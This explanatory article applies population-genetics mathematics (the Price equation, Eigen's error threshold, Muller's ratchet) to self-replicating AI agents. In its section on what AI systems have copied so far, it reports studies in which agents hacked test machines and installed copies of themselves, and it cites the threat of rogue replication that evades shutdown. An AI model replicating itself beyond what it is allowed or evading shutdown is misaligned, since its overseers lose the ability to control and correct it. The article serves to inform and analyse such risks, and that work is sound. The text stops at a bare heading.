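# Exact copying and directed variation: how AI replicators depart from population genetics

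## What is copied, what varies and what is selected

Population genetics studies, largely through mathematics, how the genetic make-up of a population changes from one generation to the next. Ronald Fisher, Sewall Wright and J. B. S. Haldane laid its foundations around 1930 to describe organisms. Much of the theory follows from two facts. An organism occasionally makes errors when copying its genome, the DNA sequence that its offspring receive, and those errors arise regardless of what the organism needs.

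An AI agent, a program that uses a large language model to act on a computer by itself, need not share the copying errors and undirected mutation of living things. It is a set of files. Computers routinely copy files without error, and a capable agent can also rewrite parts of itself because it expects the new version to work better. The mathematics of population genetics rarely depends on DNA, so it applies to files too, once each biological term has a defined counterpart.

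A replicator is anything that leaves copies of itself and whose features affect how many copies it leaves, such as a bacterium or a computer virus. A lineage is a replicator and all its descendants. Heredity means that offspring resemble their own parents more closely than they resemble the rest of the population. A mutation is a heritable change that arises in copying or storage, with a probability that doesn't depend on whether it helps.

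*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) describes a very small AI replicator. Each model had about a million parameters and reproduced by writing out a program that trained the next model. Errors in the written program were the mutations. Over three generations, 43 of 60 offspring were exact copies. The other 17 carried errors, and all of them failed to reproduce. One error changed the name under which the program saved the new model, so the next step could not find it. Hintze then padded the program with comments, which the computer ignores. A harmless error appeared (the word "ever" became "evs."), and all 20 children of that mutant inherited it. In organisms, too, most mutations that have any effect are harmful, though the imbalance is less extreme.

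Fitness is the expected number of copies that a replicator leaves in the next generation. It is not a measure of strength or intelligence, and fast reproduction alone does not guarantee it. In one of Hintze's populations, models that reproduced faster were more likely to become parents. A mutant that barely trained its successors filled 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out one generation later.

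Natural selection happens when replicators differ in ways that affect their fitness and that their offspring inherit. Chance also changes populations. Suppose that ten replicators, five red and five blue, have equal fitness, and that each of ten offspring comes from a parent picked at random. The next generation has five of each colour only about one time in four. Usually one colour gains a little, and after enough generations one of them takes over by chance. Geneticists call this genetic drift. It weakens as populations grow. The typical change in a colour's share in one generation is about 16 percentage points among ten replicators and under 2 among a thousand.

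### The parts of an AI agent

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a scaffold, also called a harness, which consists of code that runs the model in a loop, prompts that set out how it should plan, and tools such as a command line. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, compare the model in such a system to a brain. What the model has learned is in its weights, the numbers that training has adjusted, which are stored as a file. Many agents also keep notes on what they tried and what worked. These notes are part of the scaffold, but they change so much faster than the rest of it that they are worth listing separately.

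| Part | What a copy inherits | How the part can change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The whole file, bit for bit, if the agent can read it | Fine-tuning, which is further training; damage in storage or transfer |
| Code, prompts and tools | The same text files | The agent or a person edits them |
| Stored notes | Whatever the parent hands over | The agent adds to them as it works |

The condition on the weights matters because the weights of most commercial models sit on a company's server, and an agent reaches them only over the network. A copy of such an agent contains only the scaffold and, as Pan and colleagues point out, stops working when the company switches the server off. They therefore chose mainly open-weight models, whose files anyone can download.

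In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), some agents set up a copy by downloading the weights from a public repository instead of transferring the file from their own machine. The result is the same for an unaltered model. But if the parent had fine-tuned itself first, the child would have lacked the change, much as if an organism's offspring had grown from the species' reference genome.

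Copying a model's file is exact copying because it reproduces every bit, which anyone can confirm by comparing checksums, short numbers computed from a file's contents. A model can also pass on its knowledge by teaching, where a new model trains on what the old one writes, but some of the knowledge is lost. When Hintze tried this with a small commercial-grade model, the new model recovered about a third of the old one's margin over chance on a set of benchmarks.

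Through notes, an AI can hand down what it learned during its life, which organisms mostly cannot do. Biologists call such inheritance Lamarckian, after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. Researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, let successive instances of one small model read their predecessors' notes, and the success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*. The result covers only one model on one set of tests, but it shows how quickly a lineage might change through its notes alone.

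### The Price equation

In the early 1970s the population geneticist George Price found a way to split any change in a population's average into a part due to selection and a part due to imperfect inheritance. Take a trait that one can put a number on, such as an agent's score on a coding test. Write $z_i$ for its value in replicator $i$, $w_i$ for that replicator's fitness, and $\Delta z_i$ for the difference between the average value among its offspring and its own. A bar, or the letter E, marks an average over the population. From one generation to the next,

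$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

The fraction with the covariance is the selection term. The covariance is positive when replicators with more of the trait tend to leave more copies, negative when they tend to leave fewer, and zero when there is neither tendency. The other fraction is the transmission term, which is the average change in the trait from parent to offspring, weighted by the number of copies each parent leaves. A parent that leaves few copies therefore adds little to this term, as Frank (2011) makes explicit in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*.

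The proof is short, and Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, gives a version of it. Let $q_i$ be the share of the population that replicator $i$ makes up. Its offspring make up a share $q_i w_i/\bar w$ of the next generation, and their average value is $z_i+\Delta z_i$. Subtract the old average from the new one and regroup:

$$\Delta\bar z=\sum_i q_i\left(\frac{w_i}{\bar w}-1\right)z_i+\sum_i q_i\,\frac{w_i}{\bar w}\,\Delta z_i$$

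The left-hand sum is the covariance divided by mean fitness, and the right-hand sum is the transmission term. Nothing here concerns DNA, or requires changes to be small, or restricts where $\Delta z_i$ comes from. The equation is bookkeeping, as true of files as of bacteria, and for the same reason it predicts nothing until someone supplies the covariance and the change from parent to offspring. (If $w_i$ records the copies that a replicator really left, and not the number one would expect, then luck shows up in the covariance too. That is where drift enters.)

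Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, from 1930, drops out as a special case. Let the trait be fitness itself, so that $z=w$, and let offspring match their parents, so that the transmission term is zero. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, a measure of how widely replicators differ, and so

$$\Delta\bar w=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{\bar w}$$

A variance cannot be negative. Mean fitness therefore rises in every generation until all the replicators that remain are equally fit.

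*The Price equation program* (Frank, 2018) separates the variance in fitness into a part associated with an inherited gene and a part that comes from the environment. Only the inherited part carries over to the next generation. The same applies to agents. If two identical agents run on different machines and the one with the faster processor leaves more copies, those copies have no advantage once they run on ordinary machines, because their files are no better than the other agent's.

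### A worked example

Suppose half of a population has fitness 1 and half has fitness 2. The mean is 1.5 and the variance 0.25, so the selection term is 0.25 divided by 1.5, or about 0.17. Counting offspring gives the same answer. A hundred parents leave 150 offspring, 50 from the less fit half and 100 from the fitter half. If all the offspring match their parents, their mean fitness is 250/150, or about 1.67, which is about 0.17 above the parents' mean.

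If mutation leaves each offspring 0.1 below its parent, selection still adds 0.17 but transmission subtracts 0.1, so the mean is 1.57. If the parents instead redesign their offspring so that each is 0.3 above its parent, both terms are positive and the mean is 1.97.

The three cases diverge further over time. With exact copying, the mean rises from 1.67 to 1.80 and then 1.89, approaching a limit of 2. At that limit no variance is left, because selection can make the best existing type more common but cannot produce a better one. Biological mutation supplies new variance but also lowers the mean by a steady amount. In this example the loss is 0.1 per generation, which exactly cancels selection when the variance is a tenth of the mean, so a population with a mean of 1.5 needs a variance of 0.15 to keep its mean from falling. Redesign has no ceiling as long as the agents keep finding improvements,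 and it would raise the mean even in a population of identical agents, where selection has no effect.

AI replicators depart from biology in two ways, through exact copying and directed variation. In organisms, the transmission term for fitness is normally negative because most mutations that matter do harm. That steady loss accounts for both the error threshold, the highest copying error rate a lineage can tolerate, and Muller's ratchet, the gradual loss of the least damaged genomes from a small population. Exact copying sets the term to zero for every trait that the files determine. Directed variation is heritable change that someone or something makes expecting it to improve the result. It can make the term positive, but the term can also remain negative because expectations are sometimes wrong.

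If several different models copy themselves exactly but at different rates, selection acts on them as Fisher's theorem describes, until one has displaced the rest. Hintze's conclusion that a model which copies its weights exactly "does not evolve" is therefore too strong for a mixed population, though it holds for the descendants of a single model, which are all alike.

The line between the selection and transmission terms can also be drawn in more than one way. Suppose only the faster half of the population redesigns its offspring, again with a gain of 0.3. The mean rises to 1.87. In the standard form of the equation, transmission accounts for 0.2 of that rise, because the faster half produces two thirds of the offspring. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank 2012) discusses an alternative form that puts every effect of fitness into the selection term. The transmission term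 is then a plain average over parents, and accounts for only 0.15. The total is the same either way. The philosopher Samir Okasha prefers the alternative because it isolates pure transmission, while Frank sees advantages and drawbacks in both. The choice matters for agents that redesign themselves, because there are two defensible measures of how much of the gain came from design whenever the better designers also leave more copies.

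### What AI systems have copied so far

In 2024 METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, described "rogue replication" as a distinct but then hypothetical threat, in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) later tested seven leading models on the separate skills that replication requires and found that they could not yet perform all of them.

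Pan and colleagues tested whether 32 AI systems could carry out self-replication from start to finish. They counted a success only when an agent had set up a separate, running copy with the same functions as itself, and 11 of the systems did this at least once in ten attempts. The researchers had told the agents to replicate and given them access to the target machine. In further scenarios, they also saw agents copy themselves without an explicit instruction to do so.

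By May 2026 the agents no longer needed that access. Air and colleagues had them break into deliberately vulnerable test machines, and one open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, installed a working copy of itself in 33% of runs. In a separate trial the same model spread through a chain of three further machines on its own, each copy launching the next, until the researchers ended it. The paper's highest rate, 81%, was for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but that model had no access to its own weights and installed those of a different model, so the copies were not its offspring. The percentages also exclude runs in which the model refused. The paper reports a rate of 19% for the largest open-weight model, based on 9 successes in 47 runs, but the researchers had started 124.

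It is doubtful how far these results apply to real networks. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* notes that the agents knew which machines to attack and that those machines had weak defences. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, thinks the size of the files would give such an agent away on a monitored network. He knew of no case of an agent copying itself this way in the wild.

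In the most recent report, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (published by Anthropic in October), Zhou and Freeman (2026) found that models of up to 30 billion parameters can carry out many of the individual steps on household devices such as television boxes, but make mistakes when they string the steps together. Stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests, and Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. Michael Bailey, who studies botnets at Georgia Tech, told Engadget (*What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*) that he expects self-replicating models to arrive but finds the word "somewhat of a misnomer" for this work, partly because it involves sharding, or splitting one model across several devices. His objection bears on the definition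 of a replicator, because when six devices each hold a sixth of the weights, infecting a seventh does not by itself produce a second agent.

For a population to sustain itself, each copy would have to leave, on average, at least one working successor before someone shut it down. In other words, mean fitness would have to be at least 1. The success rate per attempt is only one factor in mean fitness. In the later links of the snapshot-based chains that Air and colleagues ran with their largest open-weight model, that rate was between 6% and 9%, so a copy would have needed 11 to 17 attempts to replace itself, even though nobody was defending the targets. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, accept that the copying seen so far is not a product of evolution, but argue that it opens the way to evolution outside human control. Other researchers dispute this argument.

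## The error threshold: how copying errors limit the length of a genome

A population can survive and still lose a particular sequence, because some of that sequence's offspring carry copying errors. Manfred Eigen, a German physical chemist, wanted to know how the first self-copying molecules could have retained information. In *Selforganization of Matter and the Evolution of Biological Macromolecules* (1971), he found that the error rate sets a maximum length for a sequence that selection can preserve.

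### Eigen's model

The model describes a population of sequences, each $L$ symbols long. In RNA and DNA, each symbol is one of four nucleotides. One sequence, the master, reproduces $\sigma$ times as fast as any other. The others are its mutants, and in the simplest version of the model they all reproduce at the same rate. Each symbol is miscopied with probability $u$, independently of the others. A steady outflow keeps the total number of sequences constant, so they compete for places.

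A copy is perfect only if all $L$ symbols are right, which happens with probability

$$Q=(1-u)^L\approx e^{-uL}$$

The product $uL$ is the average number of errors per copy. Eigen plotted the case of a sequence of 100 symbols. At an error rate of 0.1% per symbol, about 90% of copies are perfect. At 1%, about 37% are perfect, and at 10%, one in 38,000 is.

Now ignore the tiny chance that a further error turns a mutant back into the master. While each mutant leaves one copy, a master leaves $\sigma$ copies, and $\sigma Q$ of those are masters themselves. If $\sigma Q$ is below 1, the master loses ground to its mutants however rare it becomes, and it disappears. It persists only if

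$$\sigma e^{-uL}>1,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad L<\frac{\ln\sigma}{u}$$

For a given length, the error rate at which the two sides are equal is the error threshold.

With one error per 10,000 symbols ($u=0.0001$) and a tenfold advantage ($\sigma=10$), the limit is 2.303 divided by 0.0001, or about 23,000 symbols. At that length the average copy has 2.3 errors and one copy in ten is perfect. The master makes ten copies for every one that a mutant makes, but only one of the ten is perfect, so it produces new masters no faster than a mutant produces new mutants.

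Below the limit the master settles at a steady share of the population. Its share $x$ stops changing when $\sigma Q$ equals the average output of the whole population, $\sigma x+(1-x)$, which gives

$$x=\frac{\sigma Q-1}{\sigma-1}$$

In the same example, the master makes up 89% of the population at 1,000 symbols, 30% at 10,000, 4% at 20,000 and 0.03% at 23,000, and it is gone at 24,000. The decline is more gradual than the word "threshold" suggests. In *Quasispecies Made Simple*, Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005) compare the decline to walking down out of mountains onto a plain.

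The maximum length is proportional to the logarithm of the advantage $\sigma$, so raising $\sigma$ from 10 to 100 only doubles it, to 46,000 symbols, whereas cutting the error rate tenfold multiplies it by ten. Eigen concluded that copying has to become more accurate as genomes grow.

The limit exists because the model removes errors only by having the sequences that carry them leave fewer copies. It has no step that compares a copy with its original or repairs individual wrong symbols. When one symbol in a sequence of 23,000 is miscopied, the master's lineage therefore loses the 22,999 correct symbols too. The master's surplus offspring have to make up for these losses. With a tenfold advantage, the master can lose nine copies in ten, but a sequence longer than 23,000 symbols loses more than that.

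Errors are also the model's only source of new sequences. Eigen pointed out that adaptation would therefore be fastest when copying is just accurate enough to keep the master sequence, because mutants are then most plentiful.

### The quasispecies

Eigen described the mutants as a "comet tail" that accompanies the master. He and the chemist Peter Schuster later named the whole equilibrium mixture a quasispecies. When a sequence of 100 symbols is copied with a 1% error rate per symbol, 37% of the copies are perfect, and any particular mutant with one error makes up about 0.12%. There are 300 such mutants (100 positions, each with three wrong letters), and together they are as common as the perfect copies. The master can be the most common single sequence even when most of the population differs from it.

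Bull and colleagues cite Christina Burch and Lin Chao's experiment with φ6, a virus that infects bacteria. Burch and Chao isolated an unusually fit virus and let it multiply under unchanged conditions. Its descendants' average fitness fell to that of the culture it had come from. A quasispecies would behave this way if the isolate was a rare master that rebuilt its cloud of less fit mutants.

Above the threshold, the mathematics predicts that all possible sequences become equally common. No real population is large enough for this, because there are about $10^{60}$ possible sequences of just 100 symbols. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* therefore interprets the prediction as drift, in which the population wanders from sequence to sequence instead of staying near the master. Eigen called this loss of the master the error catastrophe, and the term is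 still used.

### Measured genomes and error rates

*Mechanisms of viral mutation* (Sanjuán and Domingo-Calap, 2016) collects genome lengths and mutation rates for about two dozen viruses. Nobody knows the master's advantage, $\sigma$, for most of them, but the formula gives the smallest value with which the master would survive. This value is $e^{uL}$, where $uL$, the error rate multiplied by the genome length, is the number of errors per genome.

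| Virus | Genome (symbols) | Errors per million symbols | Errors per genome | Advantage needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human norovirus (RNA) | 7,650 | 150 | 1.15 | 3.2-fold |
| Bacteriophage Qβ (RNA) | 4,220 | 140 | 0.59 | 1.8-fold |
| Poliovirus (RNA) | 7,440 | 90 | 0.67 | 2.0-fold |
| Influenza A (RNA) | 13,600 | 25 | 0.34 | 1.4-fold |
| Mouse hepatitis virus (RNA, a coronavirus) | 31,400 | 3.5 | 0.11 | 1.12-fold |
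| Herpes simplex 1 (DNA) | 152,000 | 0.059 | 0.009 | 1.009-fold |

The norovirus, Qβ and poliovirus are close enough to the threshold for it to matter. At their error rates, a genome of a few tens of thousands of symbols would need a master sequence with a very large advantage. Coronaviruses have the longest genomes of any RNA viruses, at 30,000 to 33,000 symbols, compared with 23,000 in the worked example. They are also the only RNA viruses known to proofread their copies.

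That pattern fits Eigen's limit but does not show that the limit caused it. Sanjuán and Domingo-Calap consider it unclear why genome size and mutation rate are linked. The rates are also rough. They are measured per infected cell, which can include several rounds of copying, and published estimates for poliovirus alone range from 22 to 300 errors per million. Furuyama, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Enlarging viral mutation estimation*, complain that virologists usually report such rates as single numbers and seldom state the uncertainty.

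Organisms with DNA genomes are far from the threshold. DNA viruses, bacteria and single-celled organisms such as yeast make roughly 0.003 errors per genome in each round of copying, whether the genome is long or short, so a master needs an advantage of only 0.3% to persist. The gut bacterium *E. coli* makes about one error per billion symbols copied. With a tenfold advantage, the formula would allow it a genome of 2.3 billion symbols. Its actual genome has 4.6 million, so something other than the error threshold must limit its length. A file of model weights is even further from the threshold, because a computer can copy it exactly.

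### Eigen's paradox and proofreading

Before there were enzymes, copying must have been much less accurate. *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* calls an error rate of 1% optimistic for that period, and even 1% would limit a sequence to about 100 symbols. Three symbols specify one amino acid, the building block of proteins, so a gene of that length could encode a protein of about 33 amino acids. Enzymes that copy genomes accurately are many times longer. Accurate copying needs an enzyme, the enzyme needs a long gene, and a long gene needs accurate copying. Biologists call this circular dependence Eigen's paradox.

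Eigen recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that this difficulty led to his work on the hypercycle, a ring of short molecules in which each helps to copy the next and the last helps to copy the first. Together, the molecules can store more information than the limit allows any one of them. *Cooperation and selfishness both occur during molecular evolution* recounts that the biologist John Maynard Smith illustrated the hypercycle with the words of "God save the queen", where each word copies the one after it and "queen" copies "God".

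The paradox also becomes less severe if many errors do no harm. If a fraction $\lambda$ of errors is neutral, only the rest count against the master, and the limit becomes

$$L<\frac{\ln\sigma}{u(1-\lambda)}$$

With three quarters of errors neutral, the permitted length is four times as great. Ádám Kun and colleagues applied this idea in 2005 to ribozymes, RNA molecules that act as enzymes. They concluded that an early organism made of RNA could have kept a genome of 7,000 to 8,000 symbols at an error rate of 0.1%. (Errors in the comments of Hintze's padded program were neutral in the same sense.)

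Once a genome is long enough to encode repair enzymes, the paradox no longer prevents it from growing longer. A proofreading enzyme removes a wrong symbol just after adding it and tries again, so the lineage no longer loses a whole sequence to each mistake.

Repairing a mismatch after copying also requires a way to tell which strand is the original. *E. coli* and related bacteria attach chemical tags to their DNA at the sequence GATC. A new strand has no tags at first, so the repair enzymes correct the untagged strand. The genome of the bacterial virus φX174 has no GATC sequences, although chance alone would produce about 20. Its DNA therefore cannot use this repair system, which Sanjuán and Domingo-Calap give as part of the reason it mutates about a thousand times faster than *E. coli*.

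### Why the threshold depends on the fitness landscape

A fitness landscape assigns a fitness to every possible sequence, and biologists picture fitness as height. Eigen's simplest landscape is a single spike, the master sequence, on a flat plain. One error lowers a sequence's fitness to the level of the plain, and further errors don't lower it any more. This last assumption produces the threshold, because mutation keeps turning some of the master's offspring into mutants, while the mutants' offspring all remain mutants.

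Suppose instead that each error lowers fitness by the same fraction $s$, however many errors a sequence already has. The mutants then lose the same share of their copies to new errors as the master does, and in an infinite population the master never disappears. Its share is $e^{-uL/s}$. With 2.3 errors per copy and a 10% fitness loss per error, that is about one sequence in ten billion, so a finite population would soon lose the master to genetic drift. There is still no error rate at which selection suddenly stops maintaining it.

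Bull and colleagues state the general condition. Let type 1 have fitness $w_1$ and lose a fraction $\mu_1$ of its offspring to mutation, and let type 2 have a lower fitness $w_2$ and lose a fraction $\mu_2$. If type 1 can mutate into type 2 but not the reverse, the threshold lies where

$$w_1(1-\mu_1)=w_2(1-\mu_2)$$

If mutation reduces both types equally, the fitter type always wins, so a threshold exists only if mutation hurts the fitter type more. Mutation back to type 1 makes the threshold less sharp because it keeps recreating the lost type, but this hardly matters in long genomes, where errors are very rarely reversed exactly. Recombination, the mixing of genomes from two parents, can raise or lower the threshold.

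These qualifications make Eigen's formula an unreliable guide to any particular organism. Bull and colleagues also noted that, as of 2005, nobody had demonstrated an error threshold experimentally.

### Losing the best sequence and dying out

The constant outflow in Eigen's model keeps the population at the same size, so it cannot go extinct. Bull and colleagues removed that restriction and plotted an example in which type 1 leaves three offspring and type 2 leaves two, but type 1 mutates twice as often. Mutants of type 1 become type 2, and mutants of type 2 die. If type 2 loses a fraction $\mu$ of its offspring to mutation, type 1 leaves $3(1-2\mu)$ unmutated offspring and type 2 leaves $2(1-\mu)$. Both leave 1.5 when $\mu$ is 25%. Above 25% type 1 vanishes, but the population keeps growing until $\mu$ reaches 50%. Type 1 on its own would have died out at 33%, so an error catastrophe can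 save a population by replacing its fastest-reproducing type with one that mutates less often.

Extinction can also happen without an error catastrophe. If every error is lethal, no mutants survive to displace the master sequence, but the population still dies out once each master produces fewer than one intact copy on average. Hintze's unpadded programs came close to this case. Since 43 of every 60 copies were exact, each parent had to produce an average of at least 60/43 (about 1.4) copies for the lineage to survive.

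The distinction bears on lethal mutagenesis, the treatment of a viral infection with drugs that raise the virus's error rate until the virus dies out. Ribavirin works this way against some RNA viruses. It resembles one of RNA's building blocks, so the virus builds it into new genomes, where it causes errors when those genomes are copied. *Potential Benefits of Sequential Inhibitor-Mutagen Treatments of RNA Virus Infections* attributes such extinctions to the virus crossing the error threshold. Bull and colleagues object that a threshold concerns one genotype's output relative to another's, whereas extinction depends on absolute output.

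Their objection seems right. Suppose that a virus would leave $R$ successful offspring if it made no errors, and that its copies carry $U$ lethal errors on average. It dies out when $Re^{-U}$ falls below 1, or when $U$ exceeds $\ln R$. This formula resembles Eigen's but doesn't include the advantage over the mutants. For $R=10$, the critical value is 2.3 lethal errors per copy, however well the mutants reproduce. *Lethal mutagenesis and evolutionary epidemiology* reaches a similar result with a fuller model, in which the critical rate depends on the growth rate of the best genotype and on how much damage mutations do.

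Bull and colleagues accept that the name makes no difference in practice, because the virus dies either way. They thought that theory allowed two outcomes at doses too low to kill the virus. More mutation might help it adapt, or might keep its average fitness low. Viruses can also evolve resistance. When researchers grew poliovirus repeatedly in ribavirin, they obtained a version whose copying enzyme was three times as accurate.

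### Survival of the flattest

A lineage can also cope with a high error rate by becoming less sensitive to errors. A fast replicator on a high, narrow peak of the fitness landscape can lose to a slower one on a low, flat peak, because fewer of the slower one's errors do serious damage. If 80% of errors ruin the fast type's copies, compared with 40% for the slow type, and the fast type reproduces 1.5 times as fast, then with an average of $U$ errors per copy it leaves $1.5e^{-0.8U}$ working copies for every $e^{-0.4U}$ that the slow type leaves. The fast type does better until $U$ reaches about 1, and the slow type does better above that.

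Wilke, Wang and colleagues (2001), in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, tested this in Avida, a software world in which small programs copy themselves with random errors and compete for space. They founded two populations from each of 40 ancestral programs, in identical environments except that one population had four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the dominant program from the low-mutation population evolved to replicate more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. The researchers then had the two programs in each of those 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. The faster program won when mutation was rare, but in every pair the slower one won once the rate was high enough, because adapting to frequent errors had made it robust to them.

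Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues (2007), in *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, looked for the effect in vesicular stomatitis virus, an RNA virus of livestock. They chose two populations with different histories, A and B, whose genomes differed at 54 positions, and let each adapt to the same cells for about 100 generations. Afterwards, population A contained the fittest individuals but also many very unfit ones. Fitness varied much less in B, even though B carried about twice as many mutations.

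A and B started in equal numbers, and A outgrew B under normal conditions. The researchers then added fluorouracil, a drug that causes mutations. B did better as the dose rose, and above about 30 micrograms per millilitre it outcompeted A. Another mutagen, azacytidine, also shifted the competition towards B.

B was probably not just better at keeping the drug out of its genome, since it still carried more mutations than A after treatment. Sanjuán and colleagues also grew 24 separate lines from each population for about 25 generations, restarting each line from a single virus at every transfer so that selection could remove little. From the loss of fitness, they estimated that the average harmful mutation lowered fitness by 0.44 on their scale in A and by only 0.06 in B. They found no significant difference in how often harmful mutations arose. B's robustness therefore came from milder damage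 per error, which the arithmetic of intact copies above leaves out. If a sequence with an error or two still reproduces almost normally, the whole cloud of mutants contributes to the lineage's success.

The experiment compares only two populations, and they differed in more than robustness. For example, B might cope better with cells weakened by the drug, though Sanjuán and colleagues argue that this would not explain all their results. They cite a similar finding in viroids, infectious RNA molecules of plants that encode no proteins, where a slow but highly variable species gained on a faster one under ultraviolet light. It is more doubtful that robustness could rescue a virus from lethal mutagenesis. O'Dea, Keller and Wilke (2010), in *Does Mutational Robustness Inhibit Extinction by Lethal Mutagenesis in Viral Populations?*, concluded from models that robustness would be unlikely to greatly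 raise the mutation rate needed for extinction.

Small neural networks that copy themselves with errors show signs of the same effect. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, lethal mutations became rarer during the experiment, while neutral and slightly harmful ones became more common. The advantage of robustness depends on a high mutation rate, which this experiment had. When replicators copy themselves exactly, there are no copying errors to survive, so a faster type outcompetes a slower, more robust one.

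## Muller's ratchet: how populations lose their least damaged genomes

Eigen's error threshold would exist even in an infinitely large population. In a finite population, chance can remove the best genomes at error rates far below the threshold. The American geneticist Hermann Muller pointed this out in 1964. He argued that an asexual population cannot produce a line with fewer harmful mutations than its least damaged line already carries. Muller likened this to a ratchet, which turns in only one direction, and in 1974 Joseph Felsenstein named the process Muller's ratchet.

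### Why a lost class does not return

A population can be divided into classes by the number of harmful mutations each individual carries. The least damaged class might have five members. Lively (2024), in *The Ratchet and the Red Queen*, describes two ways this class can disappear. All five may die by bad luck, for example in a flood, or all their offspring may acquire a new mutation. The ratchet has then clicked, and the class with one more mutation is now the least damaged.

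Chance can also remove the most damaged class, as Lively's students tend to point out, but new mutations in the class next to it soon refill it. Refilling the least damaged class requires a mutation that exactly reverses an earlier one. In a genome of 4.6 million symbols, like that of *E. coli*, an error anywhere is about 14 million times as likely as the one error that restores a particular symbol.

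Recombination makes it easier to recover less damaged genomes. If one genome has a fault in its first half and another has one in its second half, an offspring that inherits the sound half of each has neither fault. Without recombination, offspring inherit the whole genome, faults included. Most of the human Y chromosome does not recombine, and biologists think the ratchet helps explain why Y chromosomes have degenerated.

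### Haigh's model

Haigh (1978), in *The accumulation of deleterious genes in a population*, formulated the argument mathematically. In his model, the population always has $N$ individuals. Each harmful mutation multiplies fitness by $1-s$, so an individual with $k$ mutations has fitness $(1-s)^k$. Each member of the next generation has one parent, chosen at random with probability proportional to fitness. It inherits all its parent's mutations and acquires $U$ new ones on average.

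The new mutations follow a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for rare, independent events. Etheridge, Pfaffelhuber and Wakolbinger (2007), in *How often does the ratchet click?*, show how selection and mutation come into balance when the population is very large. Suppose that the number of mutations per parent also follows a Poisson distribution, with mean $\theta$. Selection lowers the mean to $\theta(1-s)$, because damaged parents leave fewer offspring, and new mutations then add $U$. The mean stops changing when

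$$\theta=\theta(1-s)+U,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \theta=\frac{U}{s}$$

In a Poisson distribution with mean $\theta$, a share $e^{-\theta}$ of individuals have no mutations at all. The least damaged class therefore has about

$$n_0=Ne^{-U/s}$$

members. With one new harmful mutation per genome ($U=1$) and a cost of 10% for each ($s=0.1$), the average individual carries ten mutations and only one in 22,000 carries none. A population of one million has about 45 such individuals. A population of 10,000 has 0.45 on average, so it will usually have none.

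After a click, the distribution returns to its old shape, shifted by one mutation. Lively illustrates this with 100,000 individuals, $U=0.2$ and $s=0.02$, for which the formula gives a least damaged class of about five. The ratchet clicked four times in 400 generations. At the end, the least damaged class again had five members, but each carried four more mutations than the members of the original class, and the population had lost about 8% of its fitness.

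### How often the ratchet clicks

Haigh concluded that mutations accumulate very slowly when the least damaged class has 25 or more members. Later work showed that this number alone does not predict the rate. *Fluctuations of fitness distributions and the rate of Muller's ratchet* (Neher and Shraiman, 2012) explains that the rate depends on the product $n_0s$, where $n_0$ is the size of the least damaged class and $s$ is how much each mutation reduces fitness, because selection takes about $1/s$ generations to counteract a chance loss of members.

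If the least damaged class has 1,000 genomes, chance typically changes its size by about 32 in one generation, the square root of 1,000, and by about 100 over ten generations. If each mutation reduces fitness by 10%, selection responds within about ten generations, so the class is practically safe from loss. If each mutation reduces fitness by only 0.1%, selection takes about 1,000 generations to respond, and in that time chance can change the class's size by about 1,000, enough to eliminate it.

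Neher and Shraiman also found that selection responds slowly when chance shrinks the least damaged class. The class grows only to the extent that its fitness exceeds the population's average, and that average does not fall at once, because most individuals descend from members of the class that lived many generations earlier. Until the average falls, the class has no extra advantage to help it recover, and further bad luck can eliminate it. This delay makes the ratchet faster than earlier approximations had suggested.

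No one has found an exact formula for the rate, even in Haigh's simple model. Etheridge and colleagues offer a rule of thumb based on the quantity

$$\gamma=\frac{U}{s\ln(NU)}$$

Clicks become exponentially rare when $\gamma$ is below one half. Between one half and 1, the time between clicks is roughly proportional to the size of the least damaged class, and above 1 clicks are very frequent. With $U=1$ and $s=0.1$, $\gamma$ is 1.09 for a population of 10,000 and 0.72 for one million. It drops below one half only at about 485 million individuals, so under these conditions even a population of many millions would slowly deteriorate.

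### Mutation load

Harmful mutations also lower fitness in a population too large for the ratchet to turn. Give an individual without mutations a fitness of 1. A share $e^{-U}$ of its offspring have no new mutations. For the least damaged class to keep a constant share of the population, its output of undamaged offspring must match the average output of the whole population, so the mean fitness is

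$$\bar w=e^{-U}$$

The mutation load is the shortfall from maximum fitness, $1-e^{-U}$, where $U$ is the average number of new harmful mutations per genome per generation. With $U=1$, mean fitness is 37% of the maximum and the load is 63%. The load does not depend on $s$, the fraction by which each mutation reduces fitness, because selection takes longer to remove milder mutations, so more of them accumulate. With $U=1$, the average individual carries ten mutations if each reduces fitness by 10%, and a hundred if each reduces it by 1%.

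The load does not grow with time, unlike the damage from the ratchet, and many organisms can tolerate it because they produce more offspring than they need. According to *Why are viral genomes so fragile?*, a viral population can keep growing only if an undamaged virus leaves more than $e^U$ successful offspring, the same condition as for lethal errors. Once mild mutations have had time to build up, they can therefore harm a population as much as lethal ones.

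### Mutational meltdown

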